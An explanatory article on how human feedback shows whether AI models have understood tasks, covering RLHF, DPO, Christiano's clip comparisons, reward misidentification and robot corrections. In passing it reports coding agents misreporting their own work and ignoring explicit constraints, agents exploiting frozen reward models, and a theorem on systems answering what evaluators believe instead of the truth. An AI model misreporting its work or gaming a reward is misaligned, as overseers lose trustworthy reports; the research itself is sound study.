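# How human feedback tells an AI model whether it has understood a task

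## What feedback can tell a model about a misunderstood task

Human feedback is information that people give an AI system about how well its behaviour served their purpose. Examples include a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, a choice between two drafts, a push that moves a robot's arm off its path, and a message that begins "no, I meant". Developers use feedback to make models more accurate, more polite and safer. They can also use it to find out whether a model has understood what someone asked it to do.

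A model misunderstands a task when it acts on a reading of the request that differs from the person's intent. Intent covers everything the person wants done, including what the request leaves unsaid. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, write fluent answers even to requests they have misread, so it is hard to tell from the wording of an answer that the model has misunderstood.

People give feedback as users or as evaluators. Users want the task done and react to the model while using it. Developers or researchers recruit evaluators to judge a model's behaviour, and these evaluators often have to guess what somebody else meant by a request.

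### Three causes of a bad answer

The reply "no" doesn't show whether a model misunderstood a task, did it badly, or did it well before the user changed their mind. Suppose a user gives a model a spreadsheet of addresses and writes "Clean up this file". The model tidies the formatting, and the user replies "no". The model may have misread the request because the user wanted duplicate rows removed. Or it may have understood that the user wanted tidy formatting but lacked the skill to do it, and garbled half the dates. Or it may have done what the user wanted, and the user then noticed how many people appeared twice in the tidy sheet and decided that this mattered more. The model should reinterpret the request in the first case, try the same task again in the second, and start a new task in the third.

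Robots can fail for other reasons too. Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues, in *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning*, distinguish errors of perception (the robot does not see the object), execution (it fails to reach it), representation (its idea of the task is incomplete or wrong) and communication. A person who says "stop, that was wrong" has detected an error, but someone still has to work out which kind it was.

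One way to tell misreading from lack of skill is to ask for the same thing differently and see whether the model can do it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, uses this test in its definition of "intent misaligned." The term applies to a model that produces one output when the user would prefer another, even though it is capable of producing the preferred output and of telling which one the user wants. A model counts as capable if careful prompting or a small amount of further training can get it to show the skill. Codex, for example, wrote worse code than it could when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs. The gap grew with the size of the model, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of misunderstanding because it excludes a model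 that had no way of telling what the user wanted, as may happen with a request like "Clean up this file."

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put the same split into a formula. For each thing the user might want, it multiplies the chance that the model infers this intent from the conversation by the chance that it answers well once it has the intent, then adds up the products. The researchers compared tasks stated in one complete message with the same tasks released in fragments over several turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored over 90% on the complete versions and 48.5% on the fragments. Since the tasks had not become harder, they attribute the drop to the model misreading what the user wants. Their evidence is that the score rose to 72.6% when another model rewrote the fragments as one full request, following rules distilled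 from a few earlier failures. Forgetting does not seem to explain the loss, since a memory system that looked up facts from earlier turns raised the smaller GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%.

There is some reason to doubt this argument's assumption that a model that knows what the user wants works as well in a cluttered conversation as in a clean one. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) had GPT 5.5 write database queries and gave it a correct restatement of the user's current request at every turn. In conversations where the user switched tasks, the restatements raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, but accuracy was 80% when the model received the complete request in one message. The two papers use different models and tests, so the comparison is loose. Still, part of the loss apparently remains after someone tells the model exactly what the user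 wants, so Liu and colleagues probably attribute too much of it to misreading.

Tack and colleagues test how models handle users who change their minds. They take a test question with a known answer, make it the last turn of a conversation, and invent the earlier turns, so they can still grade the result with the original answer key. In those earlier turns the user may hold back a detail (the intent stays fixed and is revealed gradually), give a value and later revise it, or begin with a related task and then switch. With two of each, GPT 5.5's score on school mathematics fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Revisions alone lowered the score by two points and switches alone by more than eleven. When the researchers asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user now wanted, it was right 96% of the time with two revisions and 82% with two switches.

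A user's change of mind is nobody's mistake, but it leads to a misunderstanding if the model keeps following the old request. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this intent drift in *When Users Change Their Minds*. Across 627 test cases, average scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more requirements that the user had since replaced or withdrawn.

The best count so far of how often a real user's objection points to a misreading comes from programming. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions with coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a developer, and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A language model sorted the episodes, some under more than one label. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of them, broken an explicit constraint in 38%,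 misreported its own work in 23% and written faulty code in 18%. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and got a single page that kept loading more content as the user scrolled.

The broken constraints are hard to classify by cause. An agent that keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it to stop can hardly lack the skill to comply, but one can't tell from a log whether it misread the rule or understood it and failed to apply it. Tang and colleagues attribute most of these cases to a failure to follow instructions, which groups them with requests the agent understood but carried out badly. They also note that developers often change direction once they see what the agent produces. On these figures, treating every developer objection as a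 sign of misreading would be wrong more often than right.

### What each form of feedback can convey

People say more than "no" when they can, but they often can't. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 users of chat assistants, several of whom could see that an answer was wrong but struggled to describe the fault. Others repeated the request, started a new chat or fixed the result by hand because that was quicker than explaining. The missing detail would help, because language models have trouble correcting themselves without outside help, as *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work, but can often repair an error once someone tells them where it is.

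*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats feedback in general as a choice from a set of options. A choice is informative because the person could have picked something else, so the system needs to know what the options were and how each one translates into behaviour. For example, a person can press a robot's off switch, which means "stop here", or do nothing, which means "carry on with what you were about to do". If the person presses it, a robot that knows what both options mean can conclude that the person thinks stopping is better than its plan.

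In a comparison, a person sees two results and picks the better one. If one version of the spreadsheet has tidy formatting and the other has no duplicates, the user's choice reveals a good deal about what they meant by "clean up". But if both versions have tidy formatting, the choice shows only which is neater, and a user who wanted neither can't indicate that. Most training of language models on human judgments has relied on such comparisons. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a very limited channel.

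A rating attaches a score to a single result. It shows how satisfied the person is but doesn't compare the result with another, so two stars out of five may mean the right job done badly or the wrong job done well. In a correction, the person changes the result, for example by deleting a duplicate row from a file and handing it back. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) represents a correction as the original behaviour plus a change. This gives the model an example of something better, but the model still has to work out how far the change extends. If the user deleted two duplicates out of forty, a system that assumes they considered every row will leave the other thirty-eight alone, while one that assumes they got bored will delete the rest. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody has listed the options the person was choosing from, the system may assume the wrong ones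 and draw the wrong lesson.

A follow-up message, which the user writes after seeing the answer, can convey the widest range of feedback. "I meant the duplicates" points out a misreading, "you broke the dates" points out bad work, and "actually, let's sort it by city first" adds a new request. A follow-up can also be just "wrong", which doesn't identify the problem. An answer to a clarifying question comes earlier, before the model commits to an approach. The question largely sets the options, so a user who reads "Formatting or duplicates?" may never mention the unused columns.

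In all these cases the person means to tell the model something. Metz and colleagues distinguish this explicit feedback from implicit feedback, which is evidence people give without being asked for a judgment. A user who rephrases a request probably didn't get what they wanted, but one who says nothing may be satisfied or may have given up.

### Feedback in the conversation and feedback in training

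A language model's output depends on the text in front of it and on its weights, the numbers set by training. Feedback can change either.

When a user objects in a chat, the objection becomes part of the text the model reads. The model takes account of it, well or badly, in its next answer, but its weights don't change. Unless the product stores some record of the objection and feeds it back in, the next conversation starts without it. Training changes the weights, and so changes how the model treats similar requests from everybody afterwards, but it usually comes too late for the person who complained. Jeon and colleagues argue that a robot should learn in both ways from a single event. A person who pushes the robot away wants it to move now, and the push also reveals something about what they like in general.

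The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply, given the request and the conversation. Training changes the policy by changing the model's weights. A preference pair is two outputs for the same request, labeled to show which one a person judged better.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgments to train a new policy. Developers sample outputs from a model that can already follow instructions, and evaluators compare them. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs so that the ones people preferred tend to score higher. Next, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from moving too far from the original model. The reward model makes this process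 practical because it can score millions of answers without human evaluation.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred output more probable and the rejected output less probable, relative to the starting model.

Neither method includes the evaluators' reasons for their verdicts. Suppose evaluators often prefer the spreadsheet without duplicates to the one with tidy formatting. Training may teach the model the intended lesson, that "clean up" tends to mean removing duplicates. But the file without duplicates is also shorter, so the same pairs equally support a preference for short files. Only further pairs, in which the file without duplicates isn't the shorter one, could show which lesson the model should learn.

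### Weighing an objection as evidence

Feedback, whether in a chat or in training, is evidence about intent, and Bayes' rule is a standard way to weigh it. The rule starts with the probability of each reading of the task before the feedback arrives, called the prior. It multiplies each prior by the probability of getting that feedback if that reading were correct, then rescales the products to add up to 100%, which gives the updated probability of each reading.

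In the spreadsheet example, suppose the model starts with a 60% probability that the user wants the formatting tidied, 30% that they want duplicates removed, and 10% that they want unused parts deleted. The model tidies the formatting, and the user objects. Assume that users object 20% of the time when the model's interpretation was right, because the work was poor or they have changed their minds, and 90% of the time when it was wrong.

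| What the user meant | Prior belief | Chance of an objection | Product | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the formatting | 60% | 20% | 0.12 | 25% |
| Remove duplicates | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 56% |
| Delete unused parts | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 19% |

The products add up to 0.48, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Removing duplicates is now the most likely reading, but at 56% the model would still be rash to delete rows without asking. There is a one in four chance that tidying was the correct reading and the user dislikes something else about the result. Removing duplicates is still three times as likely as deleting unused parts, because the user is equally likely to object under either reading. An objection with no explanation therefore makes tidying less likely but doesn't help the model choose between the other two.

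A fuller message does help. Suppose the user writes that the same people are still in there twice. If 40% of users who wanted duplicates removed would write something like this, against 1% of other users, this one message raises the probability that the user wanted duplicates removed from 30% to about 94%.

These results depend on the assumed reaction rates. If users are hard to please and object 60% of the time even when the model has read them correctly, tidying is still the most likely reading after the same "no", at 50% against 37.5% for duplicates. If users are reticent and object 20% of the time after a right reading and only 30% after a wrong one, the beliefs are again 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. With these priors, removing duplicates becomes more likely than tidying only if an objection is more than twice as likely after a wrong reading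 as after a right one. If the two rates are equal, an objection doesn't change the model's beliefs.

The priors matter as much. In the worked example, an objection means a misreading three times out of four, well above the 27% that Tang and colleagues found for coding agents, partly because "Clean up this file" is an unusually vague request. Priors that suit most people may also be wrong for a particular user. Liu and colleagues argue that a model short of information falls back on what an average user would mean, so at the start of every conversation it is more likely to misread someone who always uses "clean up" to mean removing duplicates. Training on feedback can improve the priors for users as a group, but evidence about that one person has to come from the current conversation or a record of earlier ones.

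Researchers can test whether language models behave as if they filled in a table like the one above, though they don't actually do so. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend flights to simulated users with fixed, hidden tastes in price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model picked one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred, which is much more informative than a bare "no". On new sets of flights, a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly went from 58% correct after the first round to 81% after the last. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%, and human volunteers from 39% to 47%. In an account of this work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) partly attribute the models' poor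 results to their often falling back on a rule of thumb, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

These models are old now, but the remedy is still instructive because it used training to improve learning within the conversation. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model that had not improved beyond 37%, on records of the ideal program's recommendations, including its early wrong guesses, and it reached 76%. The same model reached only 61% when trained on the users' true choices. Apparently, it helps to train on examples of sensible guesses made with little evidence.

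Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, later studied these two versions of Gemma. The version trained on guesses matched the ideal program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. Each version's internal activity partly revealed what it had learned about the user's tastes. The version trained on true choices had learned more about those tastes than it used in its recommendations.

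## Teaching a simulated robot to backflip by comparing video clips

The usual way of training models on human judgments took shape in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and video games and chose the better clip in each pair. Nobody told the learner what to do, either in words or in code. Earlier researchers had also trained systems on comparisons, but on much simpler tasks. In this experiment, about 900 choices were enough to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips.

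In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the system points for what it does, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in such a rule. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the developers spent two hours writing a reward function for it. The robot trained with it did flip, but less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons of video clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

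Hopper's understanding of the task was its reward model, since it received no request to interpret. If the reward model scores behaviour differently from the way the person would, the robot has misunderstood. Misunderstanding is easier to separate from lack of skill here than in a chat, because the reward model and the policy are different networks. A robot has misunderstood the task if it earns a high predicted reward for behaviour the person dislikes, while a low predicted reward means it hasn't yet learned to do what its reward model favours.

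### How the loop works

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that a reward model predicts. In the second, software picks pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who chooses one, calls them equal or says they can't compare the two. The third refits the reward model to these comparisons. The policy then trains on the updated reward model, and its new behaviour provides more clips to compare.

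The policy starts out acting at random, so the person first chooses between clips of aimless behavior. Suppose one clip shows Hopper toppling backwards and the other shows it lying still. Someone who wants a backflip will probably pick the topple. The robot then topples more often, sometimes with a little rotation, and the person can start choosing among those topples.

For most of the standard tasks, contractors read a description of one or two sentences and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. Their instructions, printed in the longer version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), are quite specific. For Hopper, whose ordinary task is to move to the right, they specify which joint to watch and that its height should break ties. Contractors who judged Atari games had to play the game for five minutes first. For the backflip, the researchers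 compared the clips themselves. The learner therefore had to work out a goal that the evaluators already knew.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model assigns a number to every moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of these numbers. Call the two scores R₁ and R₂. To predict the person's choice from them, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

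P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference counts. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

According to this formula, people choose the worse clip mainly when the two are nearly equal. But people also press the wrong key or look away, even when the right answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the example, the prediction becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or 71%. This adjustment matters most when the scores are far apart. If they differ by 10, it raises the predicted chance of choosing the worse clip from about 1 in 22,000 to 5%.

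Training then adjusts the reward model to minimise a loss, which measures how badly it predicted the choices:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ ln P(clip 2 preferred)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, the values swap, and for a tie both are 0.5. When the predicted probability for clip 1 is 71%, choosing clip 1 adds 0.35 to the loss and choosing clip 2 adds 1.23. The 10% allowance limits what any single choice can add to 3.0, so one accidental choice can't distort the reward model much.

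A single choice doesn't show which moment of the clip mattered, but over many comparisons, moments that often appear in chosen clips get higher numbers. This assumes that people judge a clip by adding up what happens in it, and the instructions encouraged this by telling contractors to consider only events they could see. Someone might instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible play, a quantity called regret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a formula based on regret avoided ambiguities about the reward that arose with the summing formula.

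### Choosing the next question

People saw less than 1% of what the learner did, so it mattered which clips they saw. In most experiments the researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions differed most.

Suppose the three models predict a 52%, 50% and 48% chance that the person prefers clip 1. All three rate the clips as about equally good, so they will probably learn little from the person's answer. If the predictions are 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is still 50%, but the models now represent different interpretations of the task, and the answer will be evidence against at least one of them.

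Choosing the pairs of clips on which the reward models disagree is a sensible idea, but on some tasks it gave worse results than picking pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and write that, ideally, one would ask the question whose answer has the highest expected value. Reward models can disagree about behaviour that has little bearing on the task, which may be why the method sometimes hurt. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up on nine Atari games, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues went back to random pairs because choosing by disagreement brought no improvement and slowed down the updates.

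The idea has worked better with language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attached 100 small reward predictors to one shared network, sampled sixteen answers to each prompt, and asked for a preference between the two answers the predictors disagreed about most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the predictors disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about "positive" and "Neutral.". The first pair differs only in wording, but a choice between the second pair shows which answer the person considers right. Choosing pairs this way gave clearly better results than choosing them at random from equally fresh answers. However, a reward model trained on real human feedback supplied all the preferences in place of a person, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can answer such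 questions reliably.

### What the comparisons achieved

| Task | Human comparisons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eight standard robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but still on the first level of Q*bert |
| Hopper doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, on one leg | 800 | Moves forward on one leg |
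| Enduro, a racing game, keeping level with other cars | 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time, but confused by changes of background |

On the robotics tasks and the ordinary Atari games, the researchers knew the true reward and hid it from the learner, so they could measure how well it had understood the task. They also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On most robotics tasks, human choices ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

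With 1,400 of the program's choices, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before success. People can reward such behaviour deliberately. In Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent beat one trained on the game's score, because an agent driving at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores.

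Hints can mislead too. Ibarz and colleagues found that their evaluators favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and that the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, evaluators marked the agent down for dying, which the game's score doesn't penalise. Evaluators can also misjudge what they see, as when a robot hand that OpenAI was training only seemed to grasp an object.

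### Feedback only at the start

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time. In one test, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, where each player tries to knock a ball past the other's paddle, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept rallies going for an extremely long time by repeating the same sequence of shots.

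An agent that can return the ball indefinitely has plenty of control over its paddle, so this looks much more like a misunderstanding than a lack of skill. The evaluators can't have caused it, because in these tests the program compared the clips using the real score, so every answer was right.

The researchers explain the problem in the longer version of the paper. The situations an agent gets into change as it learns, so a reward model fitted to clips of early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player probably misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point. From its clips, the reward model would have many chances to learn that losing a point is bad but few to learn that winning one is good. Once the agent stopped missing, it had earned most of the reward the model had learned to give.

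Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the system learns. In their main experiments on robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the untrained policy, and they collected the rest at a slowly falling rate during training. For Atari, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new comparisons kept their influence.

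The Pong result is thin evidence because it rests on one odd behaviour that appeared in some runs. The follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues is stronger. They took reward models that had already guided an agent successfully, with feedback throughout its training, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The frozen models did not do significantly better than models still receiving feedback in any of the nine games, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found behaviour that earned high predicted reward but few points in the game, so predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. When feedback continued, an evaluator could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common. Scores still dipped temporarily in some cases, but the researchers saw this kind of exploitation persist only with frozen reward models.

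### What perfect answers leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study mathematically how much people could learn about a reward function from unlimited comparisons. A reward function is only partially identifiable if other reward functions would have produced exactly the same data. The data are still good enough for a given purpose if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result.

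Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Imagine giving a robot extra points whenever it moves closer to its target and taking the points back whenever it moves away. In general, one can attach a value Φ to every situation and change the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a complete, endless run, the added terms cancel except for Φ at the starting point. If all starting points have the same Φ, comparisons of complete runs cannot show whether the reward contains these terms, and the best behaviour is the same with or without them.

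Other ambiguities can change what the agent should do. Suppose a game can end in a win, a draw or a loss, each clip shows one ending, and the person always prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 3, 1 and 0, because the choices show only the order of the endings, not how much better one is than another. Now suppose the agent can either accept a draw or take a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent should refuse it under the first set of rewards and take it under the second.

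A person who sometimes makes mistakes can convey more than one who never does. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, someone for whom a win is worth 3 and a draw 2 will choose the win 73% of the time, while someone for whom a draw is worth only 1 will choose it 88% of the time. Over enough comparisons, the rate of mistakes reveals how much more the person values a win than a draw. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people make mistakes in exactly this way and compare every possible pair of clips, of any length, any number of times, their choices determine the reward for everything that can happen in that environment, but not for impossible events.

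This theorem is reassuring, but its conditions are very demanding. Real people don't err in exactly this way, as Skalse and colleagues point out, and 700 comparisons cover a tiny part of what a robot can do. The proof also covers only the environment in which people gave the feedback. If the system moves to one where previously impossible events can happen, the comparisons contain no information about those events. In practice, much the same is true of behaviour that is possible but never appears in the clips, because the reward model can only score it by extrapolating.

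*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes cases where these extrapolations went badly wrong. The researchers took three simulated robotics tasks with known rewards and generated varied behaviour by adding different amounts of noise to a skilled policy. A program then compared 52,326 pairs of these behaviours according to the true reward, about 75 times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for a robotics task. The reward model also received all the information needed to work out the true reward.

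One task was Reacher, in which a robot arm has to bring its tip to a target. On new pairs of the same kind, the reward model predicted the right choice 96.6% of the time. But a policy trained on that reward model reached the target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. It had learned to fold the arm and spin very fast. In the training data, high joint speeds happened to correlate slightly with high reward, and the spinning robot reached speeds far beyond any in those data. The reward model wrongly scored the spinning policy much higher, at an average of 45.0, than the policy that reached the target, at 3.4.

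In another task, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. The reward model should have rewarded a short distance between the spoon and the mouth, but it learned to reward a low value for the spoon's position minus the mouth's position. In front of the face, the two measures are the same. A spoon ten centimetres in front of the mouth has a value of 10, and a spoon at the mouth has a value of 0. But a spoon ten centimetres behind the mouth has a value of −10, which earns an even higher reward. Almost all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the comparisons did little to distinguish the two rules, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. It still succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

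These results suggest that a common check on reward models, counting how often they predict people's choices on pairs held back from training, can be misleading. Tien and colleagues found that a reward model with 99.5% accuracy could lead to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a great deal on Reacher, but it didn't solve the feeding problem, because there the reward model had misused a relevant input, the spoon's position.

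A policy can go wrong like this even if the reward is correct throughout training. CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers later moved it, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent couldn't learn from the reward which one its designers meant. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

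Correcting a wrongly learned goal is harder when nobody knows which two goals are getting mixed up. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is there in 999 mazes out of 1,000, a mouse that always runs to the corner gets at least 99.9% of the possible reward, and training that stops at nearly optimal behaviour may never correct it. The paper proposes finding the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result and training on those. In theory this rules the mistake out, and in the paper's experiments it made the mistake less common. The method requires designers to be able to build the unusual mazes and to know the right reward in them.

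Choosing questions by disagreement searches for the same kind of revealing case, but in a more limited way. It can only pick from clips of what the policy already does. Reward models trained on the same clips may also share a mistake, and then they won't disagree about it. For example, if three reward models have all learned that a lower spoon position is better, they will agree about the spoon behind the head.

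Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that for some goals no amount of feedback on behaviour can guarantee the right result. They compare a system that answers questions with what it believes and one that answers with whatever its evaluators would judge to be true. As long as the evaluators are always right, both systems give the same answers and get the same feedback. Their answers differ later, on a question the evaluators would get wrong. No training method based only on behaviour is therefore certain to produce the honest system. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the other system, which probably depends on which rule is easier for the network to learn.

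### Fresh feedback since 2017

New comparisons help when the old clips fit two readings of the task and the policy's new behaviour fits only one. Once the spoon goes behind the head, for example, a person can reject that behaviour. Developers have largely adopted this practice. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models as systems trained in repeated rounds of new answers, new comparisons and a new reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models already in public use, reports that adding a new batch of comparisons reliably made the reward model more accurate on that batch but little better on older ones, apparently because each batch contained somewhat different preferences. In *PrefPI* (2026), the researchers refit their reward models every round because the policy may discover behaviour that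 the old comparisons don't cover, which is much the same reason Christiano and colleagues had.

Direct tests mostly support the practice. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that training on answers from the current policy worked clearly better than training on a fixed collection, and that neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data explained the gap by itself. Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons, collected as the model changed, to match the results of 200,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. Part of that tenfold reduction comes from choosing the questions well, not from using the changing model's answers. They extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons. Under continual updating, performance collapsed after a while, which the researchers prevented by adding a small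 positive constant to each training signal.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical argument for collecting fresh comparisons in every round. It analyses DPO with a simple class of policies and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If people compare only the original model's answers, the number of comparisons needed to bring the policy's error down to ε grows, in the worst case, as 1/ε². With fresh comparisons in every round, it grows as ln(1/ε). Cutting the error from 10% to 1% therefore takes 100 times as many comparisons when using only the original model's answers, but about twice as many when using fresh ones. Fresh comparisons help because each round moves the policy closer to the target, which makes comparisons of its new answers more informative. But the paper also shows that comparing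 a carefully designed mix of answers can bring the error down to ε in just two rounds. The choice of answers to compare may therefore matter more than the number of rounds.

Human feedback is expensive, so some researchers try to keep the reward model up to date without it. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model trains itself on the policy's latest answers. This may keep its scores from drifting as the policy changes, but it is hard to see how it could correct a misunderstanding of the task without new evidence about what people want.

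In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) report the clearest exception to the rule. They used DPO to train small language models on either the model's own fresh answers or a ready-made collection of answers from elsewhere, with a preference model standing in for the evaluators. They then measured how often another model rated the trained models' answers above a set of reference answers. Llama-3 rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with its own answers and only to 27.7% with the ready-made ones. The weaker Zephyr rose from 8.1% to just 13.7% with its own answers, but to 20.8% with the ready-made ones. After that round on ready-made answers, Zephyr also gained far more from its own answers than from ready-made ones. Phi-2, which started out weakest, got slightly worse when it was first trained on its own answers.

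Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied examples before comparisons of its own work become useful. Ibarz and colleagues had found a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents made no progress from comparisons alone and needed recordings of a human player to get started. Likewise, if Hopper had never left the ground, it would have learned very little about backflips from 900 choices between clips of it lying on the floor.

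## A robot arm that checks whether corrections fit its idea of the task

Hopper's reward model could represent a huge range of goals, and narrowing them down took hundreds of comparisons. A robot that works beside someone in a kitchen may get only a push or two as correction. Designers therefore often give such a robot a short list of features (measurable aspects of the task, such as the distance between a cup and the table) and let it learn only how much each one matters. This makes learning fast, but the person may care about something that isn't on the list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that checks for this problem before it learns from a push.

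### What a push teaches

The arm has seven joints and carries a cup along whichever path has the lowest cost. The cost is a weighted sum:

cost of a path = θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + …

In one version the features are how fast the arm moves, how far the cup is from the table, and how close it comes to a laptop. The weights, θ, are the robot's reading of the task. When a person pushes the arm, the software bends the rest of the planned path in the direction of the push and compares the two paths. The usual learning rule is then:

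new weights = old weights − α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

Here α sets the step size. If a push brings the cup closer to the table, the robot penalizes distance from the table more heavily and plans a lower path for the rest of the task.

The rule goes wrong when a person pushes the arm for a reason the robot has no feature for. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of this work, describes a person who pushes the arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her body. The robot has no feature for that distance, but the push also happens to move the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay near the table. Keeping a probability for every possible weighting, as in the spreadsheet example, would not help, because those probabilities always add up to 100%, even if every weighting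 is wrong.

### A roughly rational person

To judge whether a push makes sense, the robot needs a model of how people push. The standard one assumes that people are roughly rational, meaning that they choose better corrections with higher probability but don't always choose the best:

P(correction) = exp(−β × its cost) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all possible corrections

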